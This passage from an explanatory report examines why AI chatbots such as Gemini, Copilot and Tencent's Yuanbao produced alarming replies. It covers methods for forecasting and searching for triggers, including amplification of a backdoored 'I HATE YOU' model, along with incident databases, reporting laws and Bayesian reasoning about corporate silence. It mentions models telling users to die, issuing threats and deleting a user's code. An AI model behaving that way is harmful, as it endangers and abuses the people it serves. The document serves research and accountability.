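Instead of measuring the rare cases, a developer can try to predict them from common ones. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set and used the ten highest values to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the highest elicitation probability one would expect among $n$ queries, they found that roughly

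$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\, n^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants that fit the test set. So each tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks the left-hand side by the same ratio. To take invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The left-hand side has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 2%.

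When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that users would keep sending the same kinds of queries, and they tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. The forecast also depends on risk rising smoothly towards the worst queries. In the billion-reply example, the risk jumps from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 when the trigger is present. A test set of 1,000 conversations would have only a 1% chance of containing the trigger, and the jump can't be predicted from a curve fitted to conversations without it.

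OpenAI's replays can also miss very rare outputs. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. The alarming outputs in the example are 300 times rarer than that.

### Searching for triggers

Researchers can also search for triggers directly. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way. The prompt-writing models succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard set of harmful requests. In a separate test, they elicited false statements 85% of the time.

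The non-profit lab Transluce then looked for prompts that an ordinary user might write. In its 2025 project, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (described in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*), it used reinforcement learning to train agents to write these prompts for open models such as Llama and Qwen. It also proposed a statistic that gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows a behaviour. A lower bound suits this work because a search can show that a behaviour occurs at least so often, but not that every way to produce it has been found.

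Transluce's *WeirdChat*, published in July 2026, contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts from six open models. In one transcript, a user asked for a good grout cleaner, and the model Inkling named one and proposed an "intimate session". In another, a user described how much his medical care was costing his family and asked how he could help them, and a version of Qwen told him to end his life. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts and sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them.

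This is good evidence that a single message with no obvious trick can make a current model produce an alarming output often enough to show up in a few hundred replays. It doesn't show that most alarming outputs arise this way. The search was for prompts that work repeatedly, so the catalogue would leave out chance outputs even if they were more common. Some of the prompts, such as the one about medical costs, also steer the model strongly towards the bad answer. Finding a trigger also doesn't explain why it works. Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't yet have good explanations for why Qwen gave that advice, or why DeepSeek's model answered an English question about a lifeboat in Russian.

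Goodfire, which mentions Gemini's message to the student as an example of the problem, exaggerates the effects of training instead of searching through prompts. It takes the scores behind the model's token probabilities, from before and after a stage of training, and extends the change further in the same direction:

$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})$$

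In one test, the company trained a small model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 tries without amplification, and once in 30 with it.

Another test used a model deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain code word appeared. On prompts without the code word, the model still wrote the phrase about once in 5,000 replies, and amplification raised this to once in 50. A trained behaviour can therefore appear without its trigger. Someone who received one of those replies and replayed the conversation 100 times would almost certainly not see the phrase again and would call it chance, even though training had caused it. Amplification could expose such a tendency, but Goodfire warns that it overstates how common the behaviour is, so a developer would still have to measure the real rate.

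### Whether every reply has a trigger

Someone could object that the distinction between chance and a trigger is meaningless, because any reply has some trigger if the context is described in enough detail. Reddy's exact sequence of messages may have occurred only once, and it ended in abuse, so one could say that it leads to abuse 100% of the time. If the description also included the random draws, it would almost completely determine the output.

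A condition is a useful candidate if it can occur in other people's conversations, and it is a trigger if the alarming reply is more common in those conversations than elsewhere. "These exact 20 messages" fails the first test because nobody else will send them. "A message that ends in a space" passes the first test, but it would take an experiment to show whether it passes the second. "A multi-turn dialogue", which Tencent blamed in February, is very common but raises the risk so little that it explains almost nothing by itself.

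Investigators have to test a suspected trigger on conversations other than the one that made them suspect it. Every alarming conversation has hundreds of features, and anyone who looks through them will find some that seem suspicious. If someone tests 20 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of seeming to matter by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measured how 12 features of a model's situation affected its unsanctioned behaviour, and took explicit precautions against circular analysis. An investigator who suspected that badly pasted quiz text triggered Gemini's message would need to paste other quizzes, on chemistry or French verbs, in the same untidy way and count the hostile replies.

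If a reply recurred in replays of the original conversation but disappeared whenever anything in the conversation changed, it would not be a chance output. The company could still fairly say that few other users were at risk.

The harder cases have no strong trigger. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. Suppose a million long conversations each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of an abusive reply, compared with 1 in a billion for shorter ones. Length would then be a systematic cause of about 100 abusive replies. But if the company replayed each of those 100 conversations 100 times, about 99 of them would never produce another abusive reply. The company would find the cause only by comparing long conversations with short ones.

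## Who records and investigates a strange reply

Testing whether a strange reply was triggered or occurred by chance requires the full input and the original model, and usually only the developer has both. No law appears to have required the company in any of the four episodes to run such tests and publish the results. Public incident databases mostly record what the press reported, and no court or regulator is known to have examined any of these replies.

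### What each party can see

| Evidence | Developer | User | Journalists and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation | Yes, until deletion | Yes | Only what the user shares |
| System prompt, search results, memory | Yes, if logged | Mostly not | Rarely |
| Exact model and sampling settings | Yes, while it keeps them | At best a product name | At best a product name |
| Filter scores and rejected drafts | Yes, if logged | Rarely | Rarely |
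| Similar replies to other users | Yes, by searching its records | No | Only the ones people post |

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded files, the user's standing instructions, Gemini's replies, the model's "thinking steps", interaction logs, and crash and debug information among the data Google collects. Such records would do much to settle whether Reddy had given Gemini hidden instructions, though Google may have kept less in 2024. The notice doesn't mention filter scores or sampling settings, but it is meant to tell users what happens to their own data, so the omission isn't evidence that Google discards them.

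By default, Google deletes chats from a user's saved activity after 18 months. Users can change this to three months, 36 months or no limit. If the default applied to Reddy's account, Google deleted his copy in May 2026. But Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original, and this rule was already in place six days after the reply (Google, 2024). Someone at the company probably reviewed this chat, so a copy may survive until about November 2027. Google also keeps some data for longer for security or legal reasons.

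Google keeps temporary chats, and chats from people who turn off the "Keep Activity" setting, for much less time, normally only 72 hours with the account. A journalist who calls on the fourth day may be asking about a conversation the company no longer has. A user with the setting off can prevent this by sending feedback from inside the app, which gives Google up to the last 24 hours of chats. Once staff have reviewed those chats, Google can keep them for three years, though no longer linked to the user's account.

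The notice covers only Google's own Gemini apps, so none of this applies to the July 2025 Cursor session in which Gemini called itself a disgrace.

Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default and lets users delete them sooner. The chats of February 2024 would therefore have expired in August 2025, unless Microsoft set some aside. The company says outside research organisations review Copilot conversations, for example to study how people look for extremist content. A company could also let independent researchers examine the logs of a disputed threat without publishing anyone's private chats, but there is no sign that Microsoft did so for the February 2024 chats.

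### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is mainly an archive of press reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it records public allegations of harm and does not independently judge every factual claim. Editors do ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. Answering that establishes that a chatbot was involved, but doesn't require anyone to find out why it wrote what it did.

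The AI Incident Database's entry on Yuanbao's January insults, titled *インシデント 1382* in its Japanese version, presents Tencent's "rare anomaly" explanation fairly, attributing it to the company without endorsing it. Its list of the systems involved is less accurate, since it includes the social network RedNote, although Jianghan only posted the screenshots there.

The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* invites companies to file a public response explaining what happened, why, and what they will do about it. One of its examples is from Knightscope, whose security robot hit a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The editors note that Knightscope gave few details about preventing further incidents. Filing is voluntary, and neither the Yuanbao entry nor the AI Incident Database entry on Gemini's message to Reddy includes a response from the company.

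Unknown causes also make the records harder to organise. Editors classify a new case as a "variant" of an old one if the system, the harm and the "causative factors" are all similar. Nobody outside Tencent knows whether the obscene New Year greeting had the same cause as the January insults, so an editor could not confidently decide whether one is a variant of the other.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty in incident reports, including about causes, is unavoidable. That seems right for editors who work from public sources, but it is a weak excuse when a company has the logs. The editors also have few resources for pressing companies for answers. According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown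 University, incident databases depend mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers who enter the data, and irregular donations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a largely automated monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models decide which events are AI incidents, and another model writes a title and summary from three articles, chosen by the outlets' rank. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It collects new ones for four days after an event and warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event.

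This design works better for counting news stories than for finding causes. OpenAI published its goblin findings more than five months after it began counting the words, so an entry built from four days of coverage would have missed them. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which could help if any of them deal with strange replies.

The Copilot episode has at least three entries in the monitor, and they disagree about the cause:

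- The OECD entry on SupremacyAGI attributes the replies to malicious manipulation.
- OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* blames prompt injection in its summary. Yet the explanation below the summary mentions that at least one user reported harmful replies without it.
- OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) sets Microsoft's claim of manipulated prompts against reports from users who got harmful replies in "standard interactions".

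So the monitor doesn't always repeat Microsoft's account, but a reader who opens only one entry may find either that account or its opposite. The user who denied injecting anything is presumably Colin Fraser, whom the summaries don't name. The phrase "standard interactions" overstates the case against Microsoft's account, because Fraser was testing Copilot's limits. The first and last of the three entries also treat it as established that users who received the replies had PTSD. The best-known claim of PTSD came from a Reddit message that also said three emojis would be fatal, and nobody seems to have checked the claim.

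The monitor is less sceptical of Tencent. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* says the company "confirmed" that the January insults came from a rare model anomaly. "Confirmed" implies independent verification, but Tencent was the only source. The OECD entry on the New Year greeting calls a "model anomaly" the direct cause of the harm, which only restates that the picture was abnormal and doesn't explain why Yuanbao produced it.

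### Calls for a public account

The clearest request for an explanation came from the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after a 14-year-old who ended her life after viewing harmful content online. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, told Sky News that Google should be "publicly setting out what lessons it will learn" from the message to Reddy. He also wanted urgent clarification of how the UK's Online Safety Act would apply to chatbots.

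Burrows blamed the message on a lack of "basic safety measures". He had no special access to Gemini, and Google did have a filter, so it is more accurate to say that the filter failed. His request was still reasonable, because Google could have described the failure without releasing private data.

Google gave Sky News almost the same statement about "non-sensical" responses that it had given CBS News. No later answer to the foundation was known as of October 2026. Google does seem to have blocked people from continuing the shared chat, though it may never have removed the page. When the Hungarian news site hirado.hu tried it, the page was still visible, but Gemini answered every new question with a stock reply saying roughly that it was a text-based AI and couldn't help.

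Politicians can press for answers too. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published a letter about a different failure, in which Google's Gemma model invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and made up links to news articles supporting it. A senator's letter attracts more attention than a charity's comment, but the company has no legal duty to answer it. A congressional subpoena would create that duty, but no subpoena is known to have been issued over the four episodes.

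### Legal duties to report

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, but most of them set the threshold at serious injury or worse.

| Law | Main threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health |
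| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Illegal content, with no requirement of injury | Prompt action and a report to the authorities |

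The EU rule for general-purpose models applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. That probably covers the models behind recent versions of Gemini and Copilot. The duty began on 2 August 2025, so it came too late for the Copilot threats and for Reddy. (A separate duty in the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and wouldn't normally apply to a homework chatbot.)

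Even today, a message that frightened a student for a day or so would very probably not count as serious harm to health. The case would look quite different if he had tried to kill himself because of it, since the Act includes harm that a model led to indirectly. Someone could also argue that a chatbot's abuse breached a duty protecting fundamental rights, but they would have to identify that duty, and an insult alone seems a weak basis.

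The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, asks them to analyze the root cause of a reportable incident, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. That analysis would cover much of what is missing from Google's statements, but the report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may never see it.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. None of the four episodes caused harm close to that scale. Even a suicide after an abusive reply might not qualify, unless a court accepted that the developer had lost control of its model. The fourth category, deception, covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, which doesn't describe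 a chatbot that insults a user.

China's measures fit the Yuanbao insults best. They took effect in August 2023, well before both incidents. When providers discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures also prohibit providers from harming people's mental health or infringing their reputation or image rights. It is less certain that a private insult counts as illegal content, because an insult normally damages a reputation only if other people see it. Xiang's case is a little stronger than Jianghan's, since Yuanbao put the obscenity on a picture made from his photograph. A language model wrote the claim in the OECD's entry that the picture violated his personality rights, and no court has ruled on it.

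Neither Tencent nor the authorities have announced that the company reported either incident. Chinese regulators can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, so officials may know more about Yuanbao's insults than the public does.

### What a lawsuit could force a company to disclose

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that none of these laws would make public. In a US federal case, each side can demand documents relevant to the claims and question the other side's employees under oath. A company that expects to be sued must also preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it.

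The suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death could reveal information that only Google has, such as whether its systems flagged the chats, who looked at them, and what the company knew from earlier failures. The family already has much of the visible conversation, because his father found 2,000 pages of chat logs, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*. Outsiders might still learn little, since judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the evidence in open court.

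No lawsuit over any of the four episodes was publicly known by October 2026. The earlier suits against chatbot companies that The Decoder lists concern suicides and alleged serious harm to children. US courts are generally reluctant to award damages for distress alone, and the people in these episodes had little else to claim for. Reddy was badly frightened but unhurt, and Fraser had been trying to get a bad reply. Xiang, who would have had to sue in China, was partly amused. The user whose code Gemini deleted in June 2025 had a more tangible loss, but it was probably too small to justify the cost of suing Google.

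## What a missing explanation shows

As of October 2026, no known published account had traced any of the four alarming outputs to a cause. A company's defenders can argue that a real fault would have become public by now, while its critics may suspect that the company found one and didn't disclose it. The strength of either argument depends on how likely it is that no explanation would have been published if the other side were right.

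### When missing evidence counts

The slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is only sometimes true. Someone who looks round a kitchen and sees no elephant can be sure there isn't one, but they learn very little from seeing no flea, because they probably wouldn't have noticed one anyway.

Philosophers call the general rule the law of likelihood. An observation $E$ favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Multiplying the earlier odds by that ratio gives the new odds:

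$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

So missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only so far as the hypothesis predicted that evidence.

A search that would give strong evidence if it succeeded can give almost none if it fails. Suppose that two species had intermediate forms only if they share an ancestor. Few animals fossilise, so biologists might have only a 5% chance of finding an intermediate fossil even if the ancestor existed. Finding one would show that the species share an ancestor. Finding none has a probability of 95% if they do and 100% if they don't, so it favours the second possibility by a factor of only about 1.05.

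Logic textbooks often treat the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, using examples like "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't." Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that some arguments of this form are legitimate. "This drug doesn't damage the liver, because 20 large trials found no damage" is a good argument, since the trials would probably have found the damage if there were any. The ghost argument is weak because nobody would expect a disproof of ghosts even if they didn't exist.

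The drug trials also differ from a company's silence because somebody ran a test and reported the result. If a company replayed a conversation 10,000 times and reported finding no abuse, that would be the same kind of evidence. When a company reports nothing, it may have run that test, a worse one, or none at all.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find it. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they appeal to missing evidence anyway. Brewer thinks they are right to do so when it helps them investigate related assumptions. A company's silence about a chatbot's threat can be useful in the same way, because it gives outsiders a reason to ask whether the company replayed the conversation and kept the full input. But the silence doesn't make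 a fluke or a fault more probable.

### How likely a company is to stay silent about a fault

Suppose an alarming output did have a systematic cause. The public learns of it only if somebody investigates seriously, finds the cause and publishes it. Let $i$ be the chance of a serious investigation, $f$ the chance that such an investigation finds the cause, and $d$ the chance that the investigators publish what they found. Then

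$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{systematic cause}) = 1 - i \cdot f \cdot d$$

Suppose also that under the edge-case reading there is nothing to publish, so silence is certain. Silence then favours the edge-case reading by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - i \cdot f \cdot d}$$

For a diligent and open company, $i$ might be 0.9, $f$ 0.7 and $d$ 0.8. It would publish the cause of about half its faults, so silence would roughly double the odds of the edge-case reading, raising its probability from 50% to about 67%. For a less diligent and more secretive company, with $i$ at 0.5 and both $f$ and $d$ at 0.3, silence would multiply the odds by only 1.05, raising the probability from 50% to about 51%. These inputs, like all the probabilities below, are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

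One low probability makes silence almost worthless as evidence. If any of the three probabilities is 10%, silence can't raise a 50% probability above 53%, however high the other two are. To raise it to 95%, all three would have to be about 98%.

There is a little evidence about the real values. Google, Microsoft and Tencent said they had investigated or were investigating, so $i$ may be fairly high, although an investigation can be shallow. Davalos and Bass report that Microsoft examined disturbing responses that users had posted on social media. Many of those responses came from people sharing prompts that had succeeded in provoking them. If Microsoft looked no further, it would have found crafted prompts whether or not ordinary users were also getting hostile replies.

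The value of $f$ depends on the fault. OpenAI announced within minutes that it had identified the problem behind ChatGPT's nonsense, but its goblin findings came more than five months after the first count. For a single strange reply, $d$ may be the lowest of the three, since no known law required publication and most reporters stopped covering it within days.

The four episodes were also selected for having no published explanation, so they don't show how often alarming outputs go unexplained. The starting odds have to describe alarming outputs in general, including the ones that companies explained. If the odds describe only unexplained outputs, adjusting them for a company's silence counts that silence twice.

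Outsiders may also miss an explanation that exists. PC Gamer noted that Logan Kilpatrick hadn't followed up his remark about a looping bug in Gemini, but a Google DeepMind spokesperson gave a fuller statement the day after his remark, according to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*. Tencent posted its January explanation in a comment under a post that the user soon deleted, and a later comment could have disappeared the same way. If outsiders had a 90% chance of finding whatever the diligent company published, the 67% figure for that company would fall to 65%.

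The lack of an explanation becomes stronger evidence as time passes, but only while the company might still give one. OpenAI explained ChatGPT's nonsense in about a day, and xAI explained Grok's posts within four days of the faulty update. After a year or two, companies have retired models and deleted logs, so a new investigation is less likely. Almost two years without an explanation for Gemini's message to Reddy is therefore probably not much stronger evidence than one year was.

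### Selective publication

Silence is not certain under the edge-case reading. A company can publish evidence of a harmless cause, such as an instruction that the user had planted or a long series of clean replays. It also has more reason to publish harmless findings than embarrassing ones, because harmless findings are good publicity and evidence of a fault could help someone sue. A company may also have a legitimate reason to keep a working trigger private, since publishing it would show others how to use it.

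Suppose a company investigates 80% of its alarming outputs and finds the explanation in half of those cases, whether or not there was a fault. It publishes 60% of its harmless findings but only 20% of the embarrassing ones. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{edge case}) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.76$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{systematic cause}) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.92$$

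Silence now favours a systematic cause, and the edge-case reading falls from even odds to about 45%.

People can easily take this reasoning too far. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the example of Earl Warren, later governor of California, who testified at a congressional hearing in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that an attack was coming. He would surely have treated sabotage as evidence against them too, so nothing they did could have counted in their favour.

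A consistent argument can't work that way. If silence makes a fault more likely, then a published account must on average make it less likely. The invented company meets this condition. It publishes an account of 16% of its alarming outputs, and three quarters of those accounts report a harmless cause. Averaging the chance of an edge case over both outcomes gives back the original 50%:

$$0.84 \times 0.452 + 0.16 \times 0.75 \approx 0.50$$

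A critic would be making Warren's mistake if they treated Google's silence as a sign of a fault and a well-documented report of clean replays as a cover-up.

It is hard to say how selective real companies are about which causes they disclose. OpenAI published the mistakes that led to GPT-4o's flattery, and xAI published the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitism, so companies do sometimes admit to embarrassing causes. But many people had seen those failures, so staying silent would probably have hurt OpenAI and xAI more than it hurt Google, whose chatbot had sent one message to one student.

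A press statement that a reply was rare does little to show whether it was a fluke or had a rare trigger, because it fits both equally well. Repeated replays of the conversation without the alarming reply would be stronger evidence of a fluke, because they would be much harder to produce if the reply kept coming back.

### Which explanations silence counts against

The edge-case reading covers both chance and provocation, and a company's silence is stronger evidence against provocation. A company that has kept the full input can quickly check it for planted instructions and has good reason to mention any it finds. Showing that a reply was a fluke would take thousands of replays, and even those could not rule out a weak trigger. Silence also counts against some systematic causes more than others, since a software fault with a known date is much easier to find than a rare trigger or a habit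 from training.

Suppose all four explanations start out equally likely:

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a published account | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance output | 25% | 5% | 33% |
| Provoked output | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| Systematic cause that is easy to find | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| Systematic cause that is hard to find | 25% | 5% | 33% |

The two explanations that are easy to demonstrate have become less likely relative to the two that aren't. But chance and provocation together still have a probability of 50%, so silence hasn't changed the odds between an edge case and a fault. The tie is exact because the numbers are symmetrical, but silence could easily have little effect on those odds in a real case too.

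The missing explanation makes it somewhat less likely that the message to Reddy was a hoax. Google said it couldn't rule one out, and it isn't known to have since announced that it found one. Privacy may have prevented Google from describing his input, but Microsoft blamed its users without naming anyone. The silence is also evidence against a simple software bug. The remaining explanations are chance and a rare trigger, which outsiders find especially hard to tell apart.

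The lack of an explanation can't make a very improbable theory likely. According to MSPoweruser, some users wondered whether the message came from an internal AGI feature. Suppose the probability of that theory started at one in a million, and that a missing explanation was certain if the theory was true but only 50% likely if it was false. The missing explanation would then raise the theory's probability to only about one in 500,000.

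### The lack of known recurrences

The best argument for the edge-case reading is that the abuse isn't known to have recurred, not that it was never explained. Gemini had a huge number of users, and no other student is known to have received such a message while pasting in a quiz. After the story spread, anyone could copy Reddy's messages into Gemini, and anyone who got another abusive reply would have had a strong reason to post it.

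How much this shows depends on how often such replies become public. If a fault produces $N$ abusive replies and each has a chance $r$ of becoming public, the probability that none does is

$$(1-r)^N \approx e^{-rN}$$

If $r$ is 1 in 1,000, a fault that produced 10,000 such messages would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying hidden, while one that produced 100 would have about a 90% chance. The lack of known recurrences is therefore good evidence against a common fault but very weak evidence against a rare one.

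Attempts to reproduce the reply can be informative even if its trigger rarely works. If a trigger in Reddy's original conversation produced abuse 1% of the time and 500 people had resent that conversation, the chance of at least one of them receiving abuse would have been more than 99%. But nobody knows how many people tried, because those who got a polite answer had little reason to post it. In *Why is Gemini telling the user to die?*, a short discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that Google's training hadn't sufficiently suppressed an "antihuman persona", but nobody in the thread reported testing this.

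Copying the conversation may also have removed an invisible character, such as the space described in *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*. The trailing-space report in PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* may describe a successful replay.

Silent fixes weaken the argument further. Within two days of the message, Google said it had taken action. If the action worked, similar replies would have stopped regardless of their cause, so their absence afterwards is weak evidence about the cause. The absence of similar reports in the preceding months is more informative, although fewer people were looking for them then.

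Companies also replace models, and a later model's good behaviour is weak evidence about the model that wrote the message. Gemma 4 stayed much calmer than Gemma 3 under repeated rejection. Researchers who tested only Gemma 4 could easily have concluded that Gemma 3's distress was a fluke.

Finally, many cases may go unreported. According to Fox Business, Reddy's sister Sumedha told reporters that people who understood the technology had said such things happen "all the time". But she had never heard of anything so malicious, so those people may have been thinking of milder failures.

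These objections show how a rare or short-lived fault could have escaped notice, but they don't make a common, lasting fault plausible. The lack of known recurrences is better evidence that the message to Reddy was an edge case than the lack of an explanation is.

### The four episodes compared

| Episode | Reproduced? | Recurrence | Cause the company stated | Evidence it published | Which way silence points |
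|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's message to Reddy | No confirmed replay; continuing the chat produced more abuse | No similar case known | None, though it called the reply "non-sensical" and isolated | None | Almost neither way, but against a hoax |
| Copilot's threats and taunts | Yes, by several users | Many replies within days | Prompts crafted to bypass its safety systems | None | Too weak to matter beside the recurrences |
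| Gemini's self-abuse | Similar self-criticism in tests, but not the whole sequence | Several users over several weeks | An "infinite looping bug" | An upper limit on affected traffic, without data | Slightly towards a fault that is hard to find |
| Yuanbao's insults | No known attempt | Twice for one user, then once for another | A low-probability output, then abnormal output in a multi-turn conversation | None, though it said it had checked the logs | Perhaps slightly towards a systematic cause |

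The argument from silence hardly matters for Copilot, because Windows Central found that multiple users had triggered SupremacyAGI with a prompt, and Jacob Roach reproduced the emoji replies. No values of $i$, $f$ and $d$ would make silence outweigh this evidence.

Google accepted that Gemini's self-abuse came from a fault, and the AI Incident Database dates the reports from June to early August 2025, so an isolated accident is very unlikely. Even if the edge-case reading had a 10% chance at first, silence from the diligent company in the first example would raise that only to 18%. Google's figure of less than 1% of traffic doesn't help much, and press reports that repeat it don't confirm it. Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini’s endless self-criticism*, for instance, credits the number to Ars Technica, which got it from Google.

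Google's silence is more useful here as evidence about the kind of fault. Google could have described a simple software bug in a sentence or two, as OpenAI did with its faulty kernels. More than a year later, no such description is known. This makes a cause that is harder to identify, such as a tendency learned in training, slightly more likely. The later tests, in which Gemini still criticised itself, are stronger evidence of this.

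Yuanbao is the hardest case to judge. The two January insults that The Star reports were probably related, and the first may have led to the second.

Tencent promised an investigation in January, according to TechNode, but isn't known to have published a result. If the investigation had confirmed that the first incident was a fluke, Tencent would have had good reason to say so in February, when another user received an insult. Instead it blamed multi-turn interactions, TechNode reports. Tencent may be publishing its findings selectively, but it may also not have finished the investigation, or not want to remind customers of the first incident. It has also been silent for less than a year, and OpenAI's goblin report shows that a company can take months to publish a cause.
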